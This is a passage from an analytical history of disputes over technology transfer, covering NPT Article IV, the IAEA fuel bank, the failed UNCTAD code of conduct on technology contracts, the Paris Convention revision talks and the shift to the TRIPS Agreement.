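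The United States reads Article IV differently. According to New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, a country can claim the benefits only if it keeps its non-proliferation obligations. The paper adds that suppliers also have duties, because Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire a bomb "in any way".

The wording partly supports each side. Article III explicitly requires safeguards on exports of equipment for producing fissionable material, and bars those safeguards from hampering the trade. Its drafters evidently expected some of this equipment to be sold, which supports the developing countries. But a duty to "facilitate" exchange does not oblige any government to approve a particular sale, so it is hard to call one refusal a breach. A permanent agreement among nearly all the suppliers to withhold a whole category of technology from countries in good standing is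 harder to reconcile with the "fullest possible exchange".

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its own case by exempting India, at American urging, from the rule requiring safeguards on all nuclear activities. India could then buy foreign reactors and fuel, even though it had tested weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's members without nuclear weapons had agreed not to acquire them and had accepted full inspection for much the same access.

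Washington has also sought restrictions through bilateral deals. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes American agreements that required the United Arab Emirates, in 2009, and later Taiwan to give up making nuclear fuel. The Emirates then bought four large reactors from South Korea, and all four now produce electricity. Such terms can evidently work well for a country that mainly wants power, but not for one that wants to master the technology.

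### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The suppliers' restrictions are easier to defend if peaceful assistance makes weapons programmes more likely. Fuhrmann concluded in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that it does. In his data on cooperation agreements, countries that had received more help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, particularly if they later faced a military threat. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, increased the risk. He argued that such help gives a country people and equipment that make a bomb cheaper to attempt.

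Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation, which earlier research had overlooked even though it was the most widely available source of nuclear help. They found that countries that received IAEA fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which the agency's inspectors are meant to prevent. The finding concerns fuel-cycle projects, so it is not evidence against the agency's support for cancer clinics.

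Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to seek civilian nuclear agreements and uranium projects, so the ambition may come before the aid. The number of agreements is also a crude measure of aid, since some led to whole reactors and others to little more than a visit. Only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying a few can change a statistical result.

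In *Correspondence*, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann's article. Matthew Kroenig argued in a book that year that the danger lay in a narrower category, which he called sensitive assistance: help with bomb design, supplies of weapons-grade material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. If he is right, suppliers have good reason to restrict such assistance and much less reason to restrict ordinary reactors.

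*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) most directly challenges the idea that nuclear energy leads to nuclear weapons. It compares countries that had or were building power reactors with other countries. Those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks political obstacles offset this. Foreign purchases and visible sites give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that relies on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions.

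Hymans (2011) went further, using the case of Yugoslavia under Tito to argue that civilian cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons. A government cannot easily direct a secret project if its best physicists have contacts and job offers abroad.

Miller and Fuhrmann measure different things, so their findings do not flatly contradict each other. Miller counts only reactors that generate electricity, while the agreements Fuhrmann studies also cover research reactors like the one that produced India's plutonium. Miller also attributes the restraints largely to policies adopted by worried governments, and suggests that the old prediction that reactors would lead to bombs may have been partly self-defeating. His results are therefore good evidence that power reactors can spread safely under inspection and export controls, but they give little reason to think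 the controls were unnecessary.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A country that cannot enrich uranium has to trust foreign suppliers for its fuel, and some have broken that trust. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel to India's Tarapur power station for thirty years, but stopped after Congress tightened export law in 1978. In the 1970s Iran lent a billion dollars for a French enrichment plant in which it held a share, but after its 1979 revolution it received no enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

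The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to assure countries of a uranium supply so that they don't need to enrich their own. The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million in 2006 if governments would add $100 million, and the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the Emirates did so. Kazakhstan agreed to host the bank at a metallurgical plant in the east of the country, and the first uranium arrived in 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor.

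A country can apply to the bank if politics, rather than an ordinary commercial dispute, has interrupted its supply of enriched uranium. It must have safeguards on all its nuclear material and no unresolved compliance case before the IAEA's board. It pays the market price, and the agency uses the money to restock. The buyer receives enriched uranium but learns nothing about how to enrich it. No country applied in the bank's first years of operation.

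Many developing countries were suspicious of fuel guarantees. They expected suppliers to argue that a country with guaranteed fuel no longer needed its own enrichment plant, and that wanting one was therefore a sign of bad intentions. The IAEA's board answered that countries could use the agency's fuel bank without giving up any rights. No member voted against the bank when the board approved it in 2010, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained. In 2026 the Non-Aligned Movement was still urging caution about fuel guarantees.

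The suspicion is reasonable, though the bank may be too small to justify much of it. The board, which has seats reserved for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, decides whether a compliance case is open. The bank also stores uranium as a chemical compound that a factory must still make into fuel for a particular reactor design. Few companies can do this, and their governments could block it. The guarantee is therefore useful to a country that has quarrelled with one supplier, but would do little for a country that fears all the leading ones.

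Just before the 2026 review of the treaty, Pandey (2026) described the Article IV question as unresolved in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* It remained unresolved after the review, where the parties failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The main obstacle was a dispute over Iran, which the IAEA's board had found in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

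## The United Nations code of conduct on technology transfer, 1974 to 1995

Developing countries also sought rules for technology outside the nuclear field, but there they had nothing to offer as valuable as a promise not to build nuclear weapons. From 1975 to 1985, governments negotiated an international code of conduct for technology contracts. They agreed on most of the text but never adopted the code.

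### From the Programme of Action to the conference

The idea of a code was slightly older than the New International Economic Order. UNCTAD's board passed the resolution *Transfer of technology and code of conduct* (1974) in September 1973, and the General Assembly took up the idea in its 1974 Programme of Action. According to UNCTAD's *Transfer of Technology* (2001), the programme also called on governments to adapt commercial practices to the needs of developing countries and to stop sellers from abusing their rights.

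The Pugwash Conferences, a network of scientists that had begun as a forum on nuclear weapons, wrote the first draft of the code in 1974. Raghavan (1990), in *Pugwash for "Proper Balance" Between IPRs and Global Welfare*, calls it a basic input to the official talks. Geoffrey Oldham, a science-policy researcher quoted by the STEPS Centre, recalled that the two sides were already deadlocked when Pugwash stepped in. The Group of 77 wanted a mandatory code, and Group B wanted a voluntary one or none.

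In May 1975 experts from 43 countries met in Geneva but could not agree on a single outline, so UNCTAD's *Proposals Before the Committee on Transfer of Technology* (1975) contains rival proposals from the Group of 77 and Group B, along with a statement from the socialist countries. By November 1977 each of the three blocs had written a full draft, as UNCTAD's *Draft Texts Submitted to the Intergovernmental Group of Experts* (1978) shows. The General Assembly then called a conference of governments, which held six sessions between October 1978 and June 1985.

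Progress was quick at first. UNCTAD issued a new draft when the third session closed in May 1980. Blair (1981), in *International Technology Transfer*, listed five of its nine chapters as agreed except for one paragraph. Homer Blair, an American licensing specialist, disliked the code, so he had no reason to exaggerate its progress. He found considerable difficulties in only three chapters, on restrictive practices, institutions and the law governing contracts. The fourth and fifth sessions, in 1981 and 1983, did not resolve them.

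### The nine chapters

In the text of 5 June 1985, UNCTAD put disputed wording in square brackets and used asterisks to show which bloc had proposed it. Where the blocs disagreed too much for brackets to work, the main text has a gap and the rival versions are in appendices.

| Chapter | What the blocs had agreed | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions and scope | The code concerns knowledge, not the mere sale of goods | Whether it covers deals within one country when a party is foreign-owned |
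| 2. Objectives and principles | States may regulate technology transfer; they should recognise owners' legal rights | Whether parties "shall" or "should" avoid restrictive practices |
| 3. National regulation | Governments may review and register contracts under clear, public rules | Nothing |
| 4. Restrictive practices | Most of the wording of a list of 14 practices | The title, and the test for deciding when a practice is objectionable |
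| 5. Responsibilities of the parties | Honest negotiation, fair prices, warnings about risks, technical documents | Confidentiality and dispute clauses |
| 6. Special treatment for developing countries | Rich countries' governments should help with information, training and research | Nothing |
| 7. International collaboration | Governments should exchange information and experience | One word |
| 8. Institutions | A UN body would study and discuss the code but judge nobody | Which body, and whether a later conference could make the code binding |
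| 9. Applicable law and disputes | Nothing in the main text | The whole chapter |

Negotiators had not settled whether to include the word "business" in chapter 7. Group B wanted "restrictive business practices", a term from competition law. Without "business", the phrase could more easily cover licence terms that harmed a country's development but did not reduce competition.

Chapter 3 was a gain for the Group of 77. It recognised that governments could examine prices, set conditions for renegotiating contracts and restrict how foreign companies supplied technology, which was roughly what the registries in Latin America and India already did. In exchange, governments were to apply their rules to everyone on the same basis and protect patents effectively.

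Chapter 5 addressed several of Vaitsos's complaints about buying technology. Under it, a seller should give the buyer enough information to evaluate each part of a package, and should state the price so that the buyer could compare it with prices for similar technologies. The seller should also guarantee that the technology would suit the agreed purpose if the buyer followed the seller's instructions. But the buyer could expect extra help, such as staff training, only where practicable and, when appropriate, for payment.

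The limits of the agreed text are clearest in chapter 6. Rich countries' governments were to give developing countries the "freest and fullest possible access" to technologies whose transfer was not subject to private decisions. Where the transfer did depend on private decisions, governments were only to facilitate access "to the extent practicable". Companies owned most of the industrial technology that developing countries wanted, so the stronger promise applied to the smaller part of it. Even if countries had agreed on the whole code, it would not have obliged any company to license its technology.

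### The fourteen practices

Chapter 4 listed terms that a seller might impose on a buyer. One was tying, or making the buyer take goods or further technology it does not want. The draft allowed tying in some cases, for instance to maintain the quality of a product carrying the seller's trademark, if the seller could not adequately specify the ingredients. Another was restricting the buyer's research, including research to adapt the technology to local conditions. The chapter also listed insisting on the seller's own staff after local people had learned the work, fixing the buyer's prices, demanding payment for expired patents, and forbidding the buyer to challenge a patent it believed to be invalid.

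In an expert paper that UNCTAD published in 1988, Joel Davidow, an American competition lawyer, traced the list to national regulations, chiefly those of Mexico and Brazil. American and European competition rules had influenced those regulations, which helps to explain why the blocs could agree on a list fairly easily and then argue for years about when to apply it.

Group B wanted to qualify eight of the fourteen practices with words such as "unreasonably", "unduly" or "unjustifiably". The Group of 77 thought this would give every seller an excuse. In 1985 the president of the conference suggested removing these words from the list and saying once, at the start of the chapter, that parties should avoid the practices when they were "unduly restrictive". This simplified the list, but all the disagreement was now about what that phrase meant.

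The Group of 77 also wanted to add six practices, five of them with Group D's support. These included limits on how much the buyer could produce, unduly long contracts, and requirements that the buyer let the seller take part in its management. The president proposed leaving all six to a future review conference.

### Binding or voluntary

In its preamble, the Group of 77 declared that only a legally binding instrument could regulate technology transfer effectively, while Group B's version of the preamble described the code as "guidelines". Group D, which often sided with the Group of 77 elsewhere in the draft, chose wording that avoided the question of whether the code should be binding. Skelton (1981), in *UNCTAD'S Draft Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, saw a broader division in which the developing countries were trying to create new legal standards and both other blocs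 were defending the existing ones.

The Group of 77 gave way fairly early on the code's legal status. By 1981, according to Blair, it was willing to accept a voluntary code for six years, followed by a meeting to decide the code's legal nature. The president's 1985 text described the code as a set of "universally acceptable recommendations" and proposed a review after five years.

This concession did not reassure opponents, because a voluntary code can still have legal effects. Governments that accepted the code were to take "appropriate steps at the national level" to carry it out. Blair expected governments to use it as a basis for legislation. He also thought that inventive lawyers trying to invalidate a patent or escape a licence would cite the code in court as having at least moral force.

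### Two tests for the same licence

Group B supported the competition test, under which a licence term is objectionable only if it unduly restrains competition. Competition lawyers regard licensing as useful and always somewhat restrictive, so they object to a restriction only when it both goes beyond what the owner needs to protect its technology and significantly reduces competition in a particular market.

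The Group of 77 supported the development test, under which a contract term was objectionable if it harmed the recipient country's development. The group's officials cared more about whether local firms could export, learn and bargain on fair terms than about whether a market had enough sellers.

Suppose a Swedish company licenses its process for making water pumps to an independent Kenyan manufacturer. The licence bans exports, so the Kenyan company can sell its pumps only in Kenya. It also contains an exclusive grant-back, which requires the Kenyan company to hand over any improvement it makes for nothing in return and lets only the Swedish company license or use it elsewhere. The Kenyan company sells 4,000 pumps a year at home and could sell another 3,000 in Uganda and Tanzania. Its engineers then design a seal that keeps out river silt.

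An official applying the competition test would look at the pump market in Uganda and Tanzania. If the Swedish company holds patents there, it can keep the Kenyan pumps out anyway, and Group B's draft explicitly allowed an export ban in that case. If it has no patents there and a dozen other companies sell similar pumps, one missing competitor will hardly affect prices, so the official would probably accept the ban. If the Swedish company is the only serious supplier, the ban protects a monopoly and the official should object. The grant-back looks worse because it reduces the Kenyan company's incentive to improve the pump and gives the Swedish company control of what might have become a rival technology.

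An official applying the development test would consider the effects on Kenya. The country loses 3,000 sales a year to the export ban, however many other companies sell pumps in Uganda. The grant-back also takes away the Kenyan company's control of the first technology it has developed from the licence. The official would object to both clauses, unless the Swedish company would otherwise have refused the licence or charged much more for it.

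Now suppose that the Swedish company owns the Kenyan manufacturer, and the contract is otherwise identical.

| Clause and relationship | Competition test | Development test |
|---|---|---|
| Export ban, independent companies | Depends on patents and rival sellers abroad | Objectionable: Kenya loses 3,000 sales |
| Export ban, parent and subsidiary | Normally acceptable: the two do not compete | Objectionable: Kenya loses 3,000 sales |
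| Exclusive grant-back, independent companies | Objectionable, at least if the seller is strong in the market | Objectionable: Kenya loses control of the seal |
| Exclusive grant-back, parent and subsidiary | Normally acceptable: one company owns both sides | Objectionable: Kenya loses control of the seal |

Neither test was as clear in practice as the table suggests. Correa, an Argentine official sympathetic to the developing countries' aims, admitted that the development test was hard to define because its content depended on each country's idea of development. A company signing the pump licence could not easily predict how the next minister would judge it. The competition test had decades of court decisions behind it, but Group B countries interpreted it differently. The Brazilian lawyer Luiz Olavo Baptista pointed out that European law concentrated on abuse of a dominant position, which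 was closer to the developing countries' thinking than the American approach.

Baptista also thought that Group B was inconsistent in objecting to national policy while its own governments insisted on being able to restrict technology exports for national security. If a rich country could override a private contract to protect its security, he saw no logical reason why a poor country could not override one to protect its development.

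The negotiators tried to get around the disagreement by condemning practices that adversely affected "the international transfer of technology". Davidow thought this made no sense. An export ban may harm trade in pumps, but a Kenyan company that is barred from exporting its pumps has still received the technology to make them. His objection is strong for export bans but much weaker for limits on research or staff. A buyer that cannot experiment with a process may never learn it properly, and if technology transfer includes that learning, part of the transfer has not happened.

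### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

Group B's draft treated restrictions between a parent and its subsidiary as normally acceptable, unless they amounted to an abuse of market power. This followed from the competition test, because a multinational's managers almost always prevent its subsidiaries from competing with one another.

The Group of 77 could not easily accept such an exemption, because a lot of technology reached developing countries through subsidiaries. With an exemption, the rule on tying might not have covered the overpriced drug ingredients that Vaitsos had found in Colombia.

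Davidow replied that applying the code within a company would turn it into a code on foreign investment. The pump example partly supports him, because striking out the export ban would not be enough to obtain the exports. Kenya would have to control how the whole company divides its markets, and Davidow knew of no neutral international standard for that. He suggested either partly exempting such companies or moving the issue to a separate UN code on multinational companies, which governments were then negotiating.

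The same dispute affected chapter 1, which set the scope of the code. If the Swedish company's Kenyan subsidiary licensed the pump process to a local company, Group B would have regarded this as a domestic transaction between two Kenyan companies, which the code would not cover unless Kenya chose to apply its principles. The Group of 77 and Group D wanted the code to cover such transactions because the technology was foreign and a foreign company controlled the seller. Baptista criticised the use of different criteria in the two chapters. Group B's proposals treated a subsidiary as a separate local company when it dealt with other local companies and as part of a multinational when it dealt with its parent, which limited the code's application in both cases.

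### Whose law governs the contract

The Group of 77 originally wanted the law of the country receiving the technology to govern the contract, and that country's courts to settle disputes. Private arbitration would be possible only if that law allowed it. Group B wanted companies free to choose both the law and the arbitrators.

According to Blair, developed countries doubted that judges in developing countries would decide a case on its merits, while the Group of 77 expected the law of a developed country to be biased. He proposed using the law of a third country with an experienced legal system, but that country also had to be a developed one.

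No legal system lets companies opt out of all its rules, which gave the negotiators some common ground. The Swiss lawyer François Dessemontet gave the example of a medicine made under licence that the local health authority withdraws from sale. The companies cannot avoid the withdrawal by choosing foreign law, but they can agree in their contract how to share the loss. The president's text therefore let companies choose the law governing their contract, while preserving national rules that a contract cannot override.

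The Polish lawyer Stanisław Sołtysiński called this "yet another example of a sham compromise", because each side could read it in its own favour. A developing country could declare the price and length of a licence to be matters of public policy, leaving the companies little to choose. He proposed that governments not extend such rules to purely commercial terms and that, in return, the recipient country's law apply whenever the companies had not chosen one. His proposal would have settled more than the president's text did, but it also required governments to change their laws.

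### The business case against the code

In *United Nations International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology*, Blair predicted that regulation would slow large technology deals and stop small ones. If getting a contract through a registry cost $20,000 in legal fees and delays, that would be 2% of a $1 million licence but 40% of a $50,000 one. Blair wanted to exempt contracts worth up to $1 million over their first five years, and all sales by small businesses, universities and individual inventors.

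He also described a licence as a series of compromises. A buyer that needs only its home market may accept an export ban in exchange for a lower royalty, and a rule against export bans could prevent that bargain. He complained that the officials who decided such cases usually had no practical experience of business. This was true of the early Colombian review committee, although it did reduce royalties.

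Blair instead advised developing countries to adopt strong patent laws and strict protection for secret information. Other critics objected to the whole effort to regulate companies through the UN. The Heritage Foundation's *Multinationals*, a polemic from a conservative American think tank, listed the technology code among several such efforts.

The experts who advised UNCTAD in 1987 answered part of businesses' case against the code. They argued that companies would not necessarily face less regulation without a code, because each country could still write its own rules, and that a common standard would at least make those rules more predictable. This argument holds only if governments bring their laws into line with the standard, and the drafts were weakest on that point.

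### The breakdown of 31 May to 1 June 1985

The sixth session opened in Geneva on 13 May 1985. Within a few days Group B, Group D and China had each submitted a new opening for chapter 4, and the Group of 77 followed on 24 May. Group B wanted to judge restrictive practices by the UN competition rules the General Assembly adopted in 1980. The Group of 77 wanted to consider a practice's effects on the recipient country's development as well as the state of the market.

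Raghavan (1985), in *United Nations*, reported from Geneva on the last days of the talks. On Thursday 30 May the negotiators turned to the question of parents and subsidiaries, which they expected to be the key to resolving the other disputes. They worked through the night and drafted a tentative formula, under which restrictive practices within a multinational would not count as "inappropriate" if they complied with the recipient country's laws and declared development policies. The negotiators continued through Friday and gave up at four o'clock on Saturday morning.

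Raghavan's sources in the Group of 77 blamed hard-liners in Group B, naming the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. They said these countries would not accept this formula or any variation that in effect required multinationals to obey national law. This is one side's account of a private negotiation, but UNCTAD's text dated 31 May confirms where the talks were stuck, because the condition about national laws and development policies is still in brackets. A suggested alternative mentioned only national laws and regulations.

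Group B had a serious reason to reject the condition, quite apart from any wish to protect its companies. Although companies have to obey the law wherever they operate, the condition took away most of the value of the exemption. A government that disliked an export ban within a multinational could pass a law against it, and the exemption would no longer apply. Under the original formula, the government might only have had to announce a policy. Sołtysiński, who belonged to neither of the two main camps, called the solution merely rhetorical and had difficulty seeing how it differed from the Group of 77's original position.

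The text of 31 May was also unclear about its main test, which was whether a practice harmed the recipient country's development "and" either competition or the competitive situation. Read literally, this could require both kinds of harm. The ban on exporting Kenyan pumps would then be acceptable if enough other companies made pumps, even if the ban harmed Kenya's development. The developing countries' compromise might have protected them less than its mention of development suggested.

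The conference closed on 5 June without agreement. One participant told Raghavan that each country would now have to protect itself as well as it could, and that the multinationals might ask for an international code once enough conflicting national laws had got in their way.

### The 1987 proposal and the end of the talks

In August 1987, experts from Argentina, Brazil, Ghana, Switzerland and the United States met in Geneva at UNCTAD's invitation and proposed a settlement. Their report, which UNCTAD published with their individual papers, largely adopted Group B's position on restrictive practices. Chapter 4 would apply a competition test and also require that the practice be likely to harm trade or development. It would not cover transactions between companies under common control. The code would use the president's text on choice of law.

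In exchange, the developing countries would keep their national laws. A registry could still apply a development test, including to subsidiaries, and the duties of honest dealing in chapter 5 would also apply within multinationals. The experts noted that many of the same practices would fail both tests. Under their proposal, a Kenyan official could have objected to the pump company's export ban under Kenyan law even if the code did not prohibit it.

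Correa argued that the developing countries should accept because they had no chance of winning approval for the development test, and the other chapters already contained much of what they wanted. He warned that if the talks stopped, technology would probably come up in the world trade negotiations instead, where it would be very hard to get terms as good, and this is largely what happened.

Sołtysiński, who had sent a paper but could not attend, thought a compromise that did not require governments to adjust their laws would accomplish very little. The rules in chapter 4 would then apply only to companies, which were unlikely to judge their own contracts by vague and conflicting criteria. His criticism is hard to answer, because the experts had made the code easier to sign by reducing the obligations it imposed.

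The governments did not adopt the proposal. At UNCTAD's conference in Cartagena in 1992, they recognised that the conditions for full agreement did not exist, and the General Assembly repeated this in December 1993. UNCTAD's *Negotiations on an International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology* (1995) recommended either formally suspending the talks or closing them and publishing the results. It treated the argument over the two tests as finished because the new TRIPS Agreement on intellectual property had adopted a competition test.

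### Why the code failed

The disagreement over legal aims explains where the talks stalled. Sołtysiński observed that the chapters on which the blocs agreed covered matters on which national law seldom imposes mandatory rules. The worst disputes concerned restrictive practices and the choice of law, on which many countries had strict rules. He suspected that every bloc had assumed it would not have to change its laws.

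Despite their different legal aims, the same blocs accepted the UN competition rules of 1980, which also had to deal with parent companies and their subsidiaries. Those rules were about competition from the start, so Group B could keep its test. The technology code failed on the points where one side would have had to accept the other's purpose.

SUNS (1989), a bulletin that covered trade negotiations from the perspective of developing countries, blamed the United States and other industrial countries for protecting their multinationals. The clause that ended the talks in 1985 was about multinationals, and American business had access to the government's preparations. Blair recalled an entire day spent on chapter 5 at an informal State Department meeting in January 1981. But a competition lawyer with no interest in protecting multinationals would also have exempted transactions within a single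 company. The business lobby may have made Group B less flexible, but the available evidence does not show that it determined the bloc's position.

The Group of 77's weak leverage explains more of the failure. Correa thought that the oil crisis and the strong growth of some developing countries had supported the group's demands in the 1970s, but that it had lost most of this power by 1987. The group also used its leverage poorly. Group B had entered negotiations on codes of this kind hoping to exchange promises of good corporate behaviour for more contractual freedom and fair treatment of foreign companies, so the most valuable concession the Group of 77 could offer was a limit on its own registries. Yet its drafts let national law prevail over chapter 4, so a company could obey the code and still face any restriction a government chose to impose.

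The debt crisis came too late to explain the original deadlock. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign creditors, but progress on the code had already slowed considerably after 1980. Governments more hostile to economic regulation took office in London in 1979 and Washington in 1981, which fits the dates better but does not explain the Dutch position. Debt did make the deadlock much harder to break, because a country that urgently needed foreign money was in no position to hold out for better licence terms.

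Developing countries mostly turned towards open markets later still. The Andean countries replaced Decision 24 two years after the breakdown in Geneva. Liberalisation therefore cannot have caused the failure of 1985, but it probably ended any chance of reviving the talks. Governments relaxing their controls had less use for an international code to defend those controls. They were also giving foreign companies much of the freedom they might earlier have traded for concessions.

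### The draft as a model

By 1987, some governments had started to copy the agreed provisions into their own technology laws. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, borrowed the code's definition of technology transfer for a paper on contracts, while noting that nobody had adopted the code. Companies also reported using the draft as a reference in negotiations.

A Pugwash workshop in Turin in October 1990 recommended making this a deliberate strategy. According to Raghavan, its 25 or so participants urged developing countries to use their own proposals in technology deals with one another, and the code's provisions as a starting point for negotiations with companies from richer countries. A buyer could use chapter 5 as a checklist and ask for staff training, complete technical documents, spare parts and later process improvements, though whether it got them still depended on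 how much the seller wanted the contract.

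## Patent rules, from the Paris Convention revision to the TRIPS Agreement, 1974 to today

While UNCTAD's negotiators argued over licences, governments at another conference were trying to revise the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property, the main international treaty on patents. Developing countries wanted the power to take control of a patent away from a foreign company that did not use the invention locally. They came close to winning it in 1981 but failed in 1984. In 1994 they signed the TRIPS Agreement, a trade agreement that instead strengthened the rights of patent holders.

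### Patents that nobody used

The Paris Convention of 1883 requires governments to treat foreign inventors like their own citizens, but lets each government decide what can be patented and for how long. Brazil, a founding member, granted no patents on medicines from the early 1970s. *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, stresses how much freedom the convention left its members. It adds that the young United States refused to respect foreign intellectual property because it considered itself entitled to use foreign works.

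Developing countries mainly complained that patent owners did not "work" their patents, meaning that they did not make the product or use the process in the country that granted the patent. A 1974 UN study reported that developing countries had granted about 6% of the world's patents, that foreigners held about five-sixths of these, and that owners never used 90 to 95% of the foreign-held patents in local production. An unused patent can still do harm, because the owner can import the product while local firms may not make it. But companies leave many patents unused in rich countries too, and the study could not show how often local firms had wanted to use the patents that foreigners left unused.

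### The dispute over Article 5A

The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency that administers the Paris Convention, began preparing a revision in 1975. WIPO (1983) described the aims as better meeting the needs of developing countries and giving full recognition to inventors' certificates, the socialist countries' alternative to patents. The socialist countries (Group D) therefore had their own reason to want a new text.

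The hardest arguments were about Article 5A, which covers compulsory licences and the loss of patents. It already let a government license an unworked patent to someone else, but only after at least three years, and the owner could keep using the invention. The Heritage Foundation's *At the U.N., A Mounting War on Patents* (1982), a hostile but detailed account, sets out what developing countries wanted. After 30 months, a government could give a local firm an exclusive licence, which would stop even the patent's owner from using the invention. After five years, it could revoke the patent without first granting a licence. Importing the product would not count as working the patent.

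Exclusivity was meant to protect a local manufacturer's investment. Suppose a Ghanaian firm spends $5 million on a factory to make a patented pesticide. If its licence is not exclusive, the patent's owner can keep importing the pesticide and cut the price until the factory closes. An exclusive licence prevents this and gives the owner a strong reason to reach a deal before the deadline. However, it also makes the Ghanaian firm the only supplier, perhaps at a higher price than the imports. Nor does the licence include the owner's know-how.

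The Heritage Foundation objected that safety tests for medicines and pesticides could take ten years, so a company might lose its rights before it was allowed to sell anything. The draft would have excused patent owners who could justify the delay, but it did not define an acceptable reason. Heritage also argued that many countries had no firm capable of making the product. If so, the new licences would seldom have helped or hurt anyone.

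### Four sessions without a treaty

The first session, in Geneva in early 1980, lasted a month. The delegates spent all but one day of it arguing about how to vote, which left that one day for the proposals. Under the rule printed in WIPO's *La Propriété industrielle* (1980), they would seek consensus, but if that failed, two-thirds of the states could adopt the new text as long as no more than twelve voted against it. Group B had well over twelve members, so it could block a text if it held together. The United States could not block one alone, and it refused to recognise the rule.

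Group B split at the second session, in Nairobi in 1981. Most of its members agreed with the developing countries and Group D on the most controversial points of Article 5A, including exclusive licences. According to WIPO's *Industrial Property* (1981), the United States declared that it could not accept any treaty that allowed such licences. Australia and New Zealand, which both imported much of their technology, had the opposite complaint, that only developing countries would be able to grant them.

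The Nairobi text might have passed in a vote, but a revised convention binds only the states that accept it. If the United States had not accepted it, the new licences would probably not have covered American-owned patents, which were among the patents developing countries most wanted to use.

The compromise then failed. Companies had been lobbying against the revision since before the conference opened. PIPA, an association of American and Japanese patent specialists, had sent both governments a resolution in 1977 and had sent observers to the preparatory meetings. In October 1982 the Heritage Foundation complained that Britain, France, Switzerland and West Germany still seemed willing to give way, and urged Washington to change their minds. A month later, a British minister told Parliament that the conference would re-examine the Nairobi text (Hansard, 1982). At the fourth session, in 1984,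 no delegation offered a new amendment to Article 5A. The delegates asked for a fifth session as soon as there were "prospects for positive results" (WIPO, *Industrial Property*, 1984), but it never took place.

A developing-country view published in SUNS (1988) blamed the reversal on debt, falling exports and the new conservative governments in the West. As with the code of conduct, debt made a compromise harder to save, but it came too late to explain why the United States first refused.

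### How patents became a trade issue

American companies were dissatisfied with the Paris Convention too, because it let countries such as Brazil refuse patents on medicines. They had little hope of tightening it at WIPO, where developing countries held most of the votes. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), under which governments bargained over tariffs, suited them better because the countries with the largest markets had the most to offer there. Political scientists use the term "forum shifting" for moving a negotiation to a body where one's side is stronger.

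In a July 1982 *New York Times* article, Barry MacTaggart, an executive at the drug company Pfizer, accused foreign governments of letting their firms steal American inventions. Pfizer's chairman, Edmund Pratt, led the committee of business leaders that advised the US president on trade. Section 301 of American trade law allows penalties on imports from countries that treat American business unfairly. In 1984 Congress extended it to cover weak protection of intellectual property. Congress also made intellectual property protection a factor in deciding whether goods from developing countries could enter duty-free.

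The United States soon used these powers. It opened a case against South Korea in 1985, and the next year Korea agreed to grant patents on chemicals and medicines. Brazil refused to make similar changes, and in October 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods. These goods were well under 1% of Brazil's exports to the United States, so the penalty mattered mostly as a warning. The United States lifted the tariffs in 1990, after Brazil's government promised a new patent law.

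In March 1986 the heads of about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer, IBM and DuPont, formed the Intellectual Property Committee. They won over the main business federations of Europe and Japan, and in 1988 the three groups published a joint blueprint for an agreement. That year the US International Trade Commission reported companies' estimates that weak intellectual property protection abroad had cost them $23.8 billion in 1986, though the companies had an incentive to overestimate.

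Trade ministers opened a new round of GATT talks in Uruguay in September 1986 and put "trade-related aspects of intellectual property rights" on the agenda. India and Brazil argued that the phrase meant counterfeit goods and that patent standards belonged at WIPO. In December 1988 ministers settled eleven of the round's fifteen subjects, but not this one. The following April, developing countries agreed to negotiate on standards for patents and other rights. WIPO had split its own patent conference into two parts, and by 1991 the date of the second seemed to depend partly on the GATT talks (SUNS, 1991).

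### What each side could threaten

Governments signed the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) in April 1994 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Every country that joined the WTO had to accept TRIPS. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so a country that stayed outside the WTO would lose its guaranteed access to their markets.

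A developing country that rejected the 1994 package risked higher tariffs on everything it exported. It would also lose the concessions Western governments had offered in return, chiefly an end to textile quotas within ten years and some opening of farm trade. The Group of 77 had never been able to make a similar threat. When the talks on the code and the Paris Convention failed, companies kept their patents and went on writing contracts as before. For a country that depended on clothing exports, accepting the package could be worthwhile even if the patent rules were bad for it.

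Developing countries also hoped that common rules would protect them from Section 301. They partly got this when the United States assured a WTO panel that it would wait for the WTO's procedures before ruling that a member had broken the agreements. But the United States still publishes a yearly list of countries whose intellectual property protection it considers weak.

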